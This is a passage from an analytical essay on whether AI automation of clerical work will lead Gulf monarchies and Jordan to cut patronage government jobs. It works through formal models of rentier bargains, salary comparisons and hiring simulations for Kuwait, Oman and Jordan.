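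These strikers also had unusual leverage. The customs staff could stop oil exports, and the teachers could close schools. Most ministry clerks control nothing so urgent, and a strike in a records office might last weeks before the ruler had to respond. AI will take less leverage from these clerks because they had less to begin with, at least through their work.

The power to withhold information may be harder to take away. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a ruler who relies on software to sort reports and draft decisions can become its captive. Its example is an automated system that sent welfare recipients debt notices that were presumed correct. People could hardly contest the debts, so ministers did not learn how badly the policy was failing until the damage was enormous. Human clerks might have passed on the complaints or been overwhelmed by them. A Gulf ruler who replaces the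 clerks still depends on whoever maintains the system, but that could be a few dozen engineers or a foreign supplier. Keeping them loyal would cost far less than employing several hundred thousand citizens.

### The ruler's inequality

View one can be written as a simple rule. A ruler keeps paying a citizen if

V + A > W

where W is the wage, V is the value of the citizen's work to the ruler, and A is what the citizen's anger would cost the ruler if the pay stopped. All three are monthly amounts. V cannot be much higher than the price of the cheapest adequate replacement, because the ruler could hire the replacement instead.

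Kuwait's average government salaries, given earlier, were about 1,600 dinars a month for citizens and 640 for foreigners. If a foreigner could do the citizen's job for 640 dinars, V is at most 640, and the ruler should keep the citizen only if A is above 960. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, or about 255 Kuwaiti dinars a month. V would then fall to 255, and A would have to be above 1,345. In Jordan, the same system would cost about 590 Jordanian dinars a month, more than the average government salary there.

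| Replacement for the citizen | Wage (W), dinars a month | Price of replacement (upper limit on V) | Anger (A) needed to justify the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait: foreign employee | 1,600 | 640 | 960 |
| Kuwait: AI at $10,000 a year | 1,600 | 255 | 1,345 |
| Jordan: AI at $10,000 a year | 520 | 590 | Possibly none |

These figures are rough. The foreigners on Kuwait's payroll do different jobs from the citizens on average, and the price of AI could turn out far lower. If that price fell by more than about an eighth, the Jordanian result would reverse. Still, the figures suggest that Kuwait's rulers already pay most citizens much more than a replacement would cost, so they must put a high value on avoiding anger or have some other reason to pay, such as a sense of obligation. Automation would change their decision only if A lies between 960 and 1,345. If they think losing a typical employee's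 support would cost them 2,000 dinars a month, they will keep paying however good the software gets. The figures also suggest that automation saves the most where wages are high, so a ruler in Kuwait has more to gain from it than one in Jordan, though Jordan's government is much shorter of money.

The inequality describes an ordinary month. During a strike, V can jump because the ruler has no replacement ready and each hour may delay another tanker. AI that can take over immediately keeps V low even during a strike, so it weakens strikes more than a comparison of salaries suggests.

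A also varies for each person with how many others are dismissed at the same time. One dismissed clerk is harmless, but 100,000 could fill the streets. Drago and Laine expect companies to start by hiring fewer juniors and to lay people off only later, which provokes less resistance. A government could do the same by nominating fewer graduates each year. But companies do this under pressure from competitors, which Kuwait's Ministry of Social Affairs doesn't face, even if it is overstaffed.

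### Are the citizens of oil states poor?

If rulers neglect people whose work they do not need, the citizens of oil states should already be badly off. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that get their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour, and claim that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty."

This is wrong for Oman. Even the badly paid Omanis in private jobs described earlier earned at least 325 rials a month, or about $845. *The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes figures showing that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country, though it has poor citizens. Venezuela is a better example of poverty in an oil state.

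Drago and Laine make the more careful claim that oil wealth leads to abject poverty "in many cases", such as Equatorial Guinea, and they treat Norway as the best case among rentier states. A rich Oman is compatible with this claim, but the claim also implies that whether a ruler needs people's work does not by itself determine how he treats them. The Gulf monarchies have needed little of their citizens' labour for two generations and have paid them well throughout.

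The best reply is that Gulf rulers pay their people because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept the research supporting this, which a later section examines, but they give three reasons why it will not protect people from the intelligence curse. First, a frightened ruler still has no financial reason to invest in citizens. Second, a ruler who made concessions under threat can take them back. Third, advanced AI could detect nearly every threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. In the inequality, clerical AI lowers V, and AI for surveillance and policing lowers A.

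### What happens if the fear fades

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, offer a formal model of this fear. A ruler has rents R, gives S of them to N citizens, and chooses a policy x. The citizens can accept the offer or rebel, and a rebellion succeeds with probability p. They accept if

u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(x*)

where u is the value of money to a citizen, v is how well a policy suits the citizens (1 at best), and x* is the policy the ruler would choose if free to do so. On the left is what citizens get by staying quiet. On the right is what they can expect from revolt: all the rents and their favourite policy if they win, and no money and the ruler's favourite policy if they lose. The ruler offers just enough to make staying quiet the better choice.

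The model does not include citizens' work. The ruler pays citizens only to prevent a revolt, so automating their jobs makes no difference unless it changes R or p. If AI makes the state richer, R rises and so do the payments, because there is more to seize and each dinar matters less to the ruler. This contradicts the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which more income from AI means less for citizens. If AI makes revolt less likely to succeed, p falls and so do the payments. View one therefore holds only if the effect on p outweighs the effect on R. Desai and colleagues found patterns in welfare spending and political rights that generally fitted the model in 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, though the bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

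There is some evidence from China that surveillance reduces what a government gives its people. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators spend on everyone because they cannot tell who would organise a protest. Better surveillance lets them arrest those few people and spend less on the rest. China introduced its Golden Shield digital surveillance system in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not. Where the system was in place, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that help repression do not depend on highly accurate AI.

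However, Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not live on rents, partly because such states cannot afford to buy people off one by one. The Gulf monarchies can, and they do it with government jobs. Stopping a salary is also harder to hide than cutting a county's spending on public goods, because every former employee knows what they have lost and who took it.

It also matters which jobs a ruler automates first. Clerical AI is already in use, while Gulf rulers still rely on citizens in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits its security forces from, because those forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Until machines can replace the police, a ruler who stops paying clerks needs police who will confront the clerks when they protest. In Jordan, some of those police would be confronting their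 own relatives, because the army and the ministries recruit heavily from the same East Bank families.

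## View two: the job is the payment, so automating the work changes little

Under the previous section's inequality, a ruler keeps paying a citizen if the value of the work (V) plus the cost of the citizen's anger (A) exceeds the wage (W). View two holds that A alone exceeds W for most government posts. Software that reduces V to zero therefore changes little, because the ruler was hardly paying for the work. Economists who model patronage often go further and assume the work has no value to begin with.

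### Buying off a revolt with jobs

Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, built a model for dictatorships, with the Arab oil states in mind. A small elite receives rents R and employs L of the country's N citizens at a fixed wage w. Citizens see how many jobs there are and decide whether to revolt before they know who will get one. Staying quiet gives each of them a chance of a salary, worth wL/N on average. As in Desai and colleagues' model, a revolt succeeds with probability p and gives each an equal share of the rents. They stay quiet if

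wL/N ≥ pR/N

The elite hires just enough people to meet this condition, so L = pR/w. It would hire the same number even if the employees produced nothing, because their output does not enter the calculation.

For simplicity, Ali and Elbadawi assume that a citizen without a government job gets nothing. That is too strong, but in 2011 Omanis behaved somewhat as if it were true. After the government announced 35,000 new posts that February (other counts are higher), 37,000 Omanis reportedly resigned from private jobs to seek public ones (Hertog 2014, *Arab Gulf States*).

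A single round of hiring also leaves the people who missed out with no reason to stay quiet. Ali and Elbadawi acknowledge this and suggest that in a more accurate model, the ruler would offer new posts in every period, so that anyone still waiting might get one. Kuwait's successive batches of nominations work roughly this way. The ruler then has to keep hiring as well as keep the existing staff, because outsiders stay quiet partly in the hope of getting a post.

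The elite's alternative is repression, which costs a fraction φ of the rents. In this version of the model, a successful revolt brings each citizen a fixed benefit D, and jobs are the cheaper option if

R/N ≥ pD/φ

Repression gets more expensive as rents grow, because security forces strong enough to stop a revolt could also seize the money, and the elite has to pay them not to. The cost of buying off citizens does not rise in the same way, so rich states with few citizens should prefer jobs to repression. Between 2000 and 2007, the median Gulf monarchy spent about $6,000 per citizen a year on public wages, adjusted for local prices, which was 15 times as much as the median populous Arab oil state. It also scored 6.1 on a scale of physical rights from 0 (most repressive) to 8, compared with 2.8 for the populous states. The comparison covers few countries, and they differ in much besides oil,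 so it supports the model only weakly.

### Why rulers pay with jobs and not cash

If the work has no value, a ruler could send the money directly and avoid the expense of an office. Robinson and Verdier's *The Political Economy of Clientelism* explains that politicians prefer to give jobs because neither side can trust the other to keep a cash bargain. A voter can take the cash and support someone else, and a politician who has won can stop paying. A politician can give a job to a chosen person and can also take it away. The job ties the holder's future income to that politician's success. If a rival would give the post to someone else, the holder has a reason to want the politician to win, so the politician doesn't need to check how the holder voted.

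A monthly stipend could also go to chosen people and stop when they misbehaved, but a job gives its holder more reason to expect the payments to continue. Robinson and Verdier argue that this is so when the politician still gains from employing the person after the election. For instance, an employer who cannot watch staff closely may need to pay them well to get them to work. This reasoning is a problem for view two because it requires the work to be worth something. Once software does the work, the politician no longer has that reason to keep paying, and a promise of a job is no more believable than a promise of cash.

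*Political foundations of the resource curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2013) points out that people may also trust a job as payment simply because it is hard to undo. Automation does not remove that reason for trust. This explanation also fits the Gulf better, since government employees there are well protected from dismissal. But secure jobs give the ruler less power over the people who hold them. A Kuwaiti clerk who will keep the job whatever happens has little to lose by complaining. The ruler can still influence the clerk through promotions, allowances, and the family's hope that its next graduate will get a government job too.

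Paying people through jobs can also keep taxpayers from noticing the transfer. Easterly, Baqir and Alesina (2000), in *Redistributive Public Employment*, argue that politicians use public jobs to get around opposition to openly taxing one group to give money to another. They found that American cities with more income inequality and more ethnic division had significantly more city employees.

Italy is an example of a subsidy disguised as public employment. In *Redistribution Through Public Employment*, Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno (2001) imagine northern voters who would reject a tax to subsidise the poorer South. The government instead hires teachers and places most of them in the South, which northerners may accept because they do not know how many teachers the schools need. They estimate that about half of the public wage bill in the South was a subsidy, partly because there were so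 many posts and partly because they paid much better than other local jobs.

Kuwait's government has a less obvious need to deceive anyone, because its citizens pay almost no tax and it has openly given them cash, as in the 1,000-dinar grant of 2011. Jordan is closer to the Italian case, because families without a government salary pay sales tax that helps fund other people's salaries. A Jordanian taxpayer might accept the hiring of another 500 clerks in a land registry but object to sending those clerks' families a monthly cheque instead.

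### From an election to a throne

The politicians in Robinson and Verdier's model and in the main model of *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) need votes, so neither model directly describes a hereditary ruler. In the second model, a leader with resource income can keep it or spend it on public jobs that improve the chance of re-election but produce nothing.

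Robinson and colleagues extend their model to dictatorships by replacing the chance of re-election with the chance of survival. A dictator needs the support of less than half the population, but being unelected makes the dictator less popular. These differences affect how secure the dictator is overall but not how much security one extra job adds, so the results about hiring stay the same.

This account needs further changes to fit a monarchy. The employee offers political quiet instead of a vote, and must offer it all the time because a crisis can come in any month. The employee's tie to the patron is also weaker. An elected rival might dismiss the last government's supporters, but a Gulf ruler's successor normally comes from the same family and has good reason to keep the civil service. Even revolutionaries would inherit the oil and could go on paying salaries. A Kuwaiti clerk therefore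 depends more on the state's income than on a particular emir. East Bank employees in Jordan may have a stronger tie to the king if they expect another government to favour other families.

The number of government jobs helps show which model fits a country. A dictator who needs a small coalition should pay a small group well, so it is puzzling that Kuwait's government employs about 80% of the country's working citizens. Ali and Elbadawi's model, in which any citizen might join a revolt, explains this better. Jordan recruits more narrowly, which seems to fit Robinson and colleagues' coalition model better.

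The original version also has a flaw. In their 2013 note, Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that they had specified the leader's preferences unreasonably. With a more reasonable specification, the model no longer explained why a leader would not fire supporters after winning. They replaced it with a simpler model, which assumes that leaders keep these employees and that more jobs improve a leader's chance of staying in power. This is plausible, but it depends on whether government jobs win support, which a later section examines using surveys.

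### When an idle post is worth funding

In the simpler model, a leader gains from adding a post if

Π′ × B > (1 + Π) × W

Π is the chance of staying in power until the next period, and Π′ is how much one more post adds to that chance. B is the income the leader would have in the next period, if still in power, after paying the existing staff. The wage W is multiplied by 1 + Π because the leader pays it now, and again next period only if still in power. If the employee does work worth V, W − V replaces W.

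Suppose a ruler is considering adding 10,000 government jobs at 1,600 dinars a month, roughly the average government salary of a Kuwaiti. The jobs would cost 192 million dinars a year. Assume also, using invented figures, that the ruler has a 90% chance of still being in power next year and would then have 10 billion dinars left after paying existing staff. Without the new jobs, the ruler can expect 90% of 10 billion, or 9 billion dinars.

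If the posts raise the chance of survival to 95% and produce nothing, next year's income is 10 billion minus 192 million, or 9.808 billion. The ruler has a 95% chance of getting it, which is worth 9.318 billion. After subtracting this year's 192 million, 9.126 billion remains. The ruler is therefore 126 million better off employing the 10,000 people than not employing them.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects on survival and for staff whose work is worth 640 dinars a month, the average pay of a foreign government employee.

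| Increase in the chance of survival | Ruler's gain if the work is worth 640 dinars a month | Ruler's gain if the work is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | −120 million | −267 million |
| 3 percentage points | +78 million | −71 million |
| 5 percentage points | +275 million | +126 million |

The posts are worth funding if they add at least about 2.2 percentage points to the ruler's chance of survival when the staff do useful work, or about 3.7 points when they do none. Automation therefore changes the decision only for posts whose effect falls between those two figures. View two is correct if most posts are above that range, and view one is correct if many are within it. An actual ruler cannot measure the effect of 10,000 jobs on survival to the nearest point, and a ruler who is unsure may prefer to keep the posts.

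Income also matters, because B is what the ruler stands to lose. In Robinson and colleagues' model, a lasting resource boom increases public employment because it makes power more valuable. A boom that everyone knows is temporary reduces public employment, because the leader extracts more oil while the price is high and then has less to gain from staying in power. Like Desai and colleagues' model, this one therefore predicts larger payments, in this case through idle posts, if AI permanently raises a government's income.

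### Flat headcount, emptier days

View two predicts that the number of citizens on the payroll will stay about the same while each of them does less work. Testing this requires checking whether posts survive after their work is automated, because headcount would also stay flat if the software were useless. The payment also depends on wages, not only on the number of staff. In Ali and Elbadawi's model, hiring L = pR/w people at wage w makes the total wage bill pR, whatever the wage. They hold the wage fixed because otherwise many combinations of pay and posts would keep citizens equally quiet.

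The spread of office computers is a rough precedent for AI. Ali and Elbadawi cite figures showing that 91% of employed Kuwaitis worked for the government between 1985 and 1992, and that 47% of workers in Jordan were in the public sector in 1991. The latest figures are about 80% and 41%. The definitions probably differ, but both governments evidently remained large employers through three decades of databases and email. In August 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described Kuwait's administration as still deeply inefficient, despite a government services app and continuing automation in key ministries.

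Many Gulf posts seem to have involved little work long before AI. CNN (2016) reported that Saudi Arabia's civil service minister said on television in October 2016 that many state employees worked no more than an hour a day, "based on studies". Almost 70% of employed Saudis worked in the public sector at the time. The minister was arguing for reform, so he had a reason to choose a dramatic number. Derasat makes the milder claim that employees in many government organisations know far fewer people could produce the same output.

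When Kuwait cut office attendance to 30% in the 2026 emergency, services continued with adjusted hours, according to People Matters' *'Work to continue at no more than 30% capacity'*. The other 70% of staff may have been needed too, since some work could wait. Arab Times' *Gov't sector can increase staff level beyond 30%* (2026) also reports that bodies that needed more people could apply for permission. Still, a government looking for posts to cut had an unusual chance to learn which ones it needed. Kuwait instead restored full staffing and the seven-hour day from 3 May, according to People Matters' *Kuwait orders full return to in-office work for government employees*.

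The same government does dismiss surplus staff when they are foreign. In September 2026 the education ministry estimated that it had 33,268 more employees than it needed and ended the contracts of 7,019 expatriate teachers, according to GDN Online's *Kuwait Education Ministry terminates contracts of 7,000 teachers*. Arab Times' *7,019 Teachers Face Termination as Kuwait Moves to Cut KD 42 Million* (2026) calls this the first phase of a restructuring. The expected saving of 42 million dinars a year comes to about 500 dinars a month per teacher, less than a third of the average Kuwaiti government salary, so dismissing Kuwaitis would probably have saved more per person. View two predicts the choice to dismiss foreigners, because the government pays them for teaching and little else and has no reason to keep surplus teachers. If later phases remove Kuwaitis too, the case will count against view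 two.

But low output does not prove a political motive. Derasat's explanation is partly that administrators' output is hard to measure, so managers everywhere can expand their departments without an auditor being able to object. Italy's figures are also inconclusive. Postal workers in the North each handled ten times as many letters as those in the South, and tax staff in the North each collected six times as much revenue. But southerners had lower incomes to tax, and a rural post office needs someone at the counter even if few people write letters.

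### What if everyone can see that the office is idle?

If government jobs work because they disguise a transfer, AI could expose it. Taxpayers may tolerate 50 licensing clerks when they do not know how long a licence takes to process, but they will find that harder once an app issues a licence in a minute.

Saudi civil servants were outraged by the minister's remark and angry at the officials who had called them lazy, according to The New Arab's *Saudis angered by minister's 'one-hour work day' comments* (2016). They evidently minded being told that they did not earn their salaries, which suggests that the appearance of work matters to the people being paid as well as to those paying them. An openly idle post might therefore buy less goodwill than a busy one at the same wage.

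But offices can create new work to make their employees look busy. Derasat describes Gulf employees who invent procedures and complicate existing ones because promotion requires them to look indispensable. A ministry that automates its licences could have one official approve each licence and another review the approvals. In Kuwait, employees may not even need to look busy to justify their jobs, because Ali and Elbadawi cite earlier research that found that people in the Gulf saw government employment as a citizen's right. The objection is stronger in Jordan, where taxpayers without a government job have more reason to ask what the clerks do.

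### Paying for the clerk and the software

Another objection is that AI makes idle staff more expensive. The wage does not change, but the government gets less work for it, and if it buys the software and keeps the clerk, it pays twice for one job.

At Drago and Laine's imagined price of $10,000 a year, software to do one employee's work would cost about 16% of an average Kuwaiti salary. A ruler who already pays an employee 1,600 dinars a month mainly for political reasons might well accept paying 1,855 for the employee and the software together. In Jordan, the same software would cost more than a clerk's salary, so the government would probably leave the work to the clerk until the price fell.

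Governments still have to pay for these jobs. The IMF (2026) expects the Kuwaiti central government's deficit to reach 8.7% of GDP in 2025/26 and 9.4% in 2026/27, and to keep widening after that. Kuwait's savings can cover deficits of this size for years, but a finance minister who knows that software could do the work has a stronger argument against each new post. *Essays on Oversized Public Employment and Rentier States*, a thesis on why governments overhire, calls for realism about attempts to make the civil service leaner, because such attempts may conflict with politicians' incentives.

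A government short of money could also keep the posts and let inflation reduce the value of the pay. This is less visible than dismissals, and no employee loses everything. But if the total wage bill keeps people quiet, as in Ali and Elbadawi's model, lower pay without more posts also weakens the bargain. A ruler could avoid that by spreading the same money over more citizens, each with less work and lower pay, which would bring Kuwait closer to the low-paid bargain Jordan already has.

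## View three: shrinking state hiring endangers the ruler

In Ali and Elbadawi's account, the hope of a post in the next round of hiring helps keep outsiders quiet. According to view three, AI will take that hope away. A ministry whose software drafts its letters has little reason to replace a clerk who retires, so it can shrink without dismissing anyone. The remaining clerks keep their salaries, but the graduate who would have filled the empty post gets nothing and has less to lose by protesting.

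### The citizens left out

The political scientist Steffen Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that young citizens without government posts already form a new social class in the Gulf. Tight budgets and growing populations have put government jobs out of reach for many of them. These outsiders must look for work in private firms, where they compete with migrants who accept much lower pay. Hertog writes about budgets and population rather than AI, so automation would add to an existing problem.

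In *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*, Hertog (2023) divided the six monarchies by oil income per person. Young people in the three poorer states had lost the informal guarantee of a government job that their parents enjoyed. The three richer states had more money to keep hiring, but he expected them to face similar problems in the long run. The table compares his grouping with the number of citizens who were teenagers in mid-2021 and are now in their early twenties. The figures come from GLMM's *GCC*, which has none for the UAE.

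| Country | Citizens aged 15–19, mid-2021 | Average for each year of age | Job guarantee for young citizens (Hertog, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1,846,634 | 369,000 | Lost |
| Oman | 227,832 | 46,000 | Lost |
| Bahrain | 65,131 | 13,000 | Lost |
| Kuwait | 149,268 | 30,000 | More money to maintain it |
| Qatar | 27,939 | 6,000 | More money to maintain it |

Oman and Kuwait each have slightly under 400,000 citizens in government jobs, but Oman has about 50% more teenagers. If 4% of these employees left each year and both governments replaced them all, Kuwait would have jobs for about half the young people reaching working age, and Oman for about a third. Bahrain has few young people, so its main problem is money. Hertog adds that sectarian bias in who benefits makes the divide worse. Qatar has too few citizens to fill many more jobs, according to the Economic Research Forum's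 *Qatarisation* (2025), so view three hardly applies there.

Hertog thinks rentier theory must revise its claims about class and inequality, including the claim that classes hardly form in an oil state. Outsiders depend on the labour market, which gives them common interests, such as how many migrants the government admits and on what terms. Labour organisations that represent outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, possibly because employers save less by hiring migrants who have better pay and rights, which makes citizens easier to employ.

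Hertog also uses the divide between insiders and outsiders to help explain the region's unrest since the late 2000s. The size of the new class is harder to estimate. Hertog (2020) estimated that about 70% of Gulf citizens' jobs were in government, but the other 30% includes well-paid bankers as well as shop assistants and leaves out the unemployed.

### Halving a graduate's chances

Suppose a state employs 400,000 citizens, about as many as Kuwait does, and 4% of them leave each year, opening 16,000 posts. If 20,000 new job seekers want one and the government fills every vacancy, each has an 80% chance of being hired. If the government instead buys software and fills only half of the vacancies, that chance drops to 40% at once, while the payroll shrinks by only 2% in the first year.

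For S posts, a share q of staff leaving each year, a share r of the vacancies filled and J job seekers, the formulas are

chance of a post = rqS/J

yearly fall in staff = q(1 − r)

Halving r immediately halves the chance of getting a post, but it reduces the payroll much less because only a few people leave each year. The table covers ten years in the hypothetical state. The last column assumes that everyone who fails to get a post applies again every year.

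| Year | Posts filled | Staff at end of year | Chance if only new job seekers apply | Chance if earlier applicants also keep applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 16,000 | 400,000 | 80% | — |
| 1 | 8,000 | 392,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 7,379 | 361,568 | 37% | 11% |
| 10 | 6,670 | 326,829 | 33% | 5% |

After ten years the state still employs about 327,000 citizens and has dismissed no one. But it has hired only 73,000 of the 200,000 people who sought a post, leaving 127,000 without one. If it had filled every vacancy, only 40,000 would have gone without a post. Some of the 127,000 would find private work or stop looking, so the real chance of a post in year ten would be between 5% and 33%.

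A ruler who halves hiring disappoints thousands of families in the first year, when the savings are still very small. At Kuwait's average government salary for citizens, leaving 8,000 posts empty would save about 154 million dinars in a full year, or 1.5% of what the state pays its employees. The true figure would be lower because new graduates earn less than the average.

Rulers may still find it easier to leave posts unfilled than to dismiss staff, because a graduate who never gets a nomination cannot tell whether software, the budget or her degree was the reason. But the number of people left out of state jobs grows, and a ruler who considers one vacancy at a time may not notice.

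None of this requires AI. A government could halve its hiring to save money, and the IMF has already advised Kuwait to hire only enough people to replace those who retire. In the example, that rule would keep a new job seeker's chance at 80%. AI gives governments a reason to hire fewer people than retire, because a ministry can leave a clerk's post empty without the work piling up.

### Private offices may hire less too

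Gulf governments have tried to move outsiders into private firms, often by requiring firms to employ a minimum share of citizens. The UAE planned to spend about $6.53 billion between 2021 and 2025 to place 75,000 Emiratis in private jobs, according to the research institute AGSI. That is about $87,000 per job. The government hoped citizens would hold 10% of private jobs by the end of the period.

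Many citizens see shrinking state hiring as a loss. In *Reforms or deforms* (2025), Emiratis describe anxiety about leaving secure state jobs for precarious private ones, and some fear that citizens and foreigners will eventually swap places. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs told DW that unease was growing across the Gulf for similar reasons.

AI now threatens some of these private jobs too. In Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf*, Anil Khurana expects AI to affect junior and mid-level office jobs most. Foreigners hold most of these jobs, but new Saudi and Emirati workers are training for them too. In *Navigating the AI Revolution*, Naufal (2025) lists data entry clerks, customer service staff and bookkeepers among the occupations AI could take over, and notes that foreigners fill many, if not most, of these jobs.

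Neither source gives a reliable number. Naufal says the data are too thin for a full estimate. Khurana forecasts that AI will create more Gulf jobs than it destroys by 2030, but calls some of the figures illustrative, and the employment totals behind them are inconsistent. Khurana writes that citizens hold 85% of 12 million government jobs, which would be about 10 million, but also that only 6 million citizens are employed in total.

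Quotas would protect citizens who already have private-sector jobs better than those looking for them. Suppose a firm with 100 office workers meets a 10% quota by employing ten citizens. If AI lets it manage with 60 workers, the quota falls to six. The firm could dismiss 40 foreigners and keep all ten citizens, but the quota would not require it to hire another citizen until five of them had left. A government could raise the quota, though firms would then have to pay for staff they do not need, much as ministries do.

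New kinds of work might make up for these losses. Khurana lists AI specialists, robotics technicians and data scientists, but says that education and training programmes typically take five to ten years to produce results, and someone who graduates in 2027 cannot wait that long. Graduates who give up on private firms will apply to the ministries instead, which increases J in the formula. If the number of new job seekers in the hypothetical state rises from 20,000 to 25,000, the chance of a post falls from 40% to 32% without any further cut in hiring.

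### Jordan's queue

Jordan's government could keep people hopeful for years without giving them jobs. Its Civil Service Bureau used to rank applicants for government posts on a waiting list, partly by how long ago they had graduated and applied. The list cost the government almost nothing. Applicants did not know when their turn would come, but they could expect to move up, so they had a reason to wait.

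For most of them the wait had become hopeless. Fayez al-Nahar, who heads the commission that replaced the bureau, said in November 2026 that the list still held about 449,000 applications (Khaberni, *رئيس الخدمة والإدارة العامة*, 2026). On the same day he said the public sector had 220,000 employees (Khaberni, *الأردن.. 220 ألف موظف يعملون في القطاع العام*, 2026). If 4% of those employees left each year and the government replaced them all from the list, it would need about 51 years to reach the last applicant. Some applicants have surely found other work, so the real queue is shorter, but new graduates also want government jobs.

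Jordan has been replacing the queue with open competition, in which ministries advertise vacancies and candidates take tests. Khaberni published one round of these notices on 16 November in *الأردن.. وظائف حكومية شاغرة ودعوات لإجراء اختبارات تنافسية* (2026). Open advertisement accounted for 70% of public hiring in the first half of 2026, according to a government progress report in Saraya News' *70% نسبة التوظيف عبر الإعلان المفتوح في القطاع العام*.

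The government still draws on the list. Al-Nahar also said that 89% of the people the government appointed had applications on it, as reported in Saraya News' *الإدارة العامة": لا تضحية بالكفاءة و89% من المعينين من أصحاب الطلبات*. If both percentages describe the same group of hires, at least 59% of the new employees had been on the list but got their jobs through an advertisement. People on the list can therefore still get a post, but they have lost their place in the order.

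This matters most to those who have waited longest. Under the old rules, waiting improved an applicant's position, but an employer who wants experience may count those years against them. Jo24's *الخشمان للحكومة* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Zuhair al-Khashman, who leads a parliamentary bloc, asked the government what would happen to the people on the list and how it could ask for experience from someone who had spent years unemployed in an official queue.

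Open competition should select better staff, and Jordan had reason to adopt it regardless of AI. But it would also make replacing staff with software easier. When a government that hires from a ranked list stops hiring, every applicant can see that their rank has stopped improving. Under open competition, the government can advertise fewer posts each year. A candidate who fails a test may blame herself or suspect that someone with better connections got the job, but she is unlikely to find out about posts the ministry never advertised.

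### Are outsiders a threat?

Outsiders may be too weak to endanger a ruler. In *Insiders and outsiders* (Economic Research Forum, 2023), a paper on Arab countries outside the rich Gulf, Hertog describes insiders as the better organised group. Outsiders occasionally demonstrate, but mostly for government jobs and seldom for changes to the whole system. A ruler can respond by hiring some of the protesters, who then become insiders with something to lose.

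Many outsiders also live on an insider's salary. During protests in Oman in 2021 over austerity and the shortage of civil service jobs, a young woman in Sohar told Responsible Statecraft, "If my family would let me, I'd be out in the streets protesting". Parents with government jobs have good reason to keep their children at home, so one salary may deter a whole household from protesting. This pressure may affect women most, since Noria Research notes that their access to oil wealth in Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman was often indirect. Surveys in four Gulf states, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2016, suggest that governments can also frighten people into inaction even as their benefits shrink.

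But the family's restraint depends on someone in the family having a state job. In the hypothetical state, about 146,000 employees leave over ten years and only 73,000 replace them, so fewer and fewer young people have a parent or sibling on the payroll. Pensions would slow this change, because a retired father still has an income he does not want to risk. The effect might take a generation to appear, and until then a ruler could wrongly conclude that shrinking state hiring is safe.

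Scattered people also sometimes organise. Ennis (2020), in *Citizenship without belonging*, criticises Gulf research for tending to treat citizens as uniformly privileged, and describes Omani job seekers who have pressed their demands since 2011 and used shared hashtags. Public pressure has also changed policy. *The Arab Spring Effect on Labor Politics in Bahrain and Oman* finds that both governments sped up the nationalisation of private jobs after the 2011 uprisings, as part of an effort to contain unrest, and that trade unions gained collective bargaining in workplaces.

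If outsiders mainly want government jobs, their protests could still be expensive for a ruler who has just automated those jobs. Facing protests in 2011, Oman promised at least 35,000 government posts. In the hypothetical state, a concession of that size would reverse almost half of the ten-year staff reduction.

Forcing a ruler to spend money falls far short of overthrowing him. The clearest case of an outsider setting off a ruler's fall is Mohamed Bouazizi, the unlicensed Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation triggered the Arab uprisings. Tunisia's president had no oil fortune to pay for tens of thousands of new jobs at short notice. Jordan's king has none either, so view three is a more serious warning for Jordan than for Kuwait.

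## View four: the bargain can be rewritten as income or as different work

According to view four, a government that automates an office can change what it gives citizens for their support, rather than keep idle staff or cut their posts. In one version, the state pays a citizen income, a regular sum that requires no job, and stops creating posts for people who need a salary. In the other, citizens keep their posts but do different work. In terms of view one's inequality, a citizen income is a payment to avoid anger (A), while redesigning jobs is an attempt to raise the value of the work (V) again.

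### Hertog's plan for Kuwait

Hertog's *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait* (2020) proposes a "resource dividend", an unconditional cash grant for adult citizens. Most of the initial money would come from energy subsidies, which favour richer households because they use more electricity and fuel. The government could therefore start paying people before it cut any government jobs.

The costing starts from savings of 1.8 billion dinars a year. Shared equally, that would give every Kuwaiti, including children, 112 dinars a month, according to Hertog's slides in *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*. Hertog prefers to give 213 dinars (about $700) to each adult outside government, about 70 to each child, and 60 to each government employee to cover higher energy bills.

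Every type of citizen household in the slides would gain. A couple in the lowest spending group with no government job would gain about 1,409 dinars a year per family member, while a couple in the highest group with two government jobs would gain 26. Citizens can all gain because foreigners and companies also use subsidised energy, and they would pay the higher prices without receiving the grant. Hertog expects their losses to be small.

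The next stage would reduce the number of posts. In *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, Hertog (2020) considers mass layoffs politically unrealistic. Instead, the government would stop hiring, let the workforce shrink, and offer payouts to people who resign. Anyone who left would move to the higher grant for adults outside government. At the time, Kuwaitis in government earned about $1,400 a month more than those in private firms. The first grants would narrow that gap by about $500, and Hertog estimates that cutting the payroll by 10% would fund another $650 a month for adults outside government, leaving a gap of $250.

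The $650 looks too high if the savings come from salaries alone. The slides imply that about 410,000 adults were outside government, so the extra grant would cost roughly 980 million dinars a year. A 10% cut meant about 33,500 posts, and cutting each one would have to save more than 2,400 dinars a month, about 50% more than today's average salary of 1,600. Office costs and pension contributions may explain some of the difference. At today's salaries and staff numbers, a 10% cut would fund an extra grant of about 130 dinars ($420) a month.

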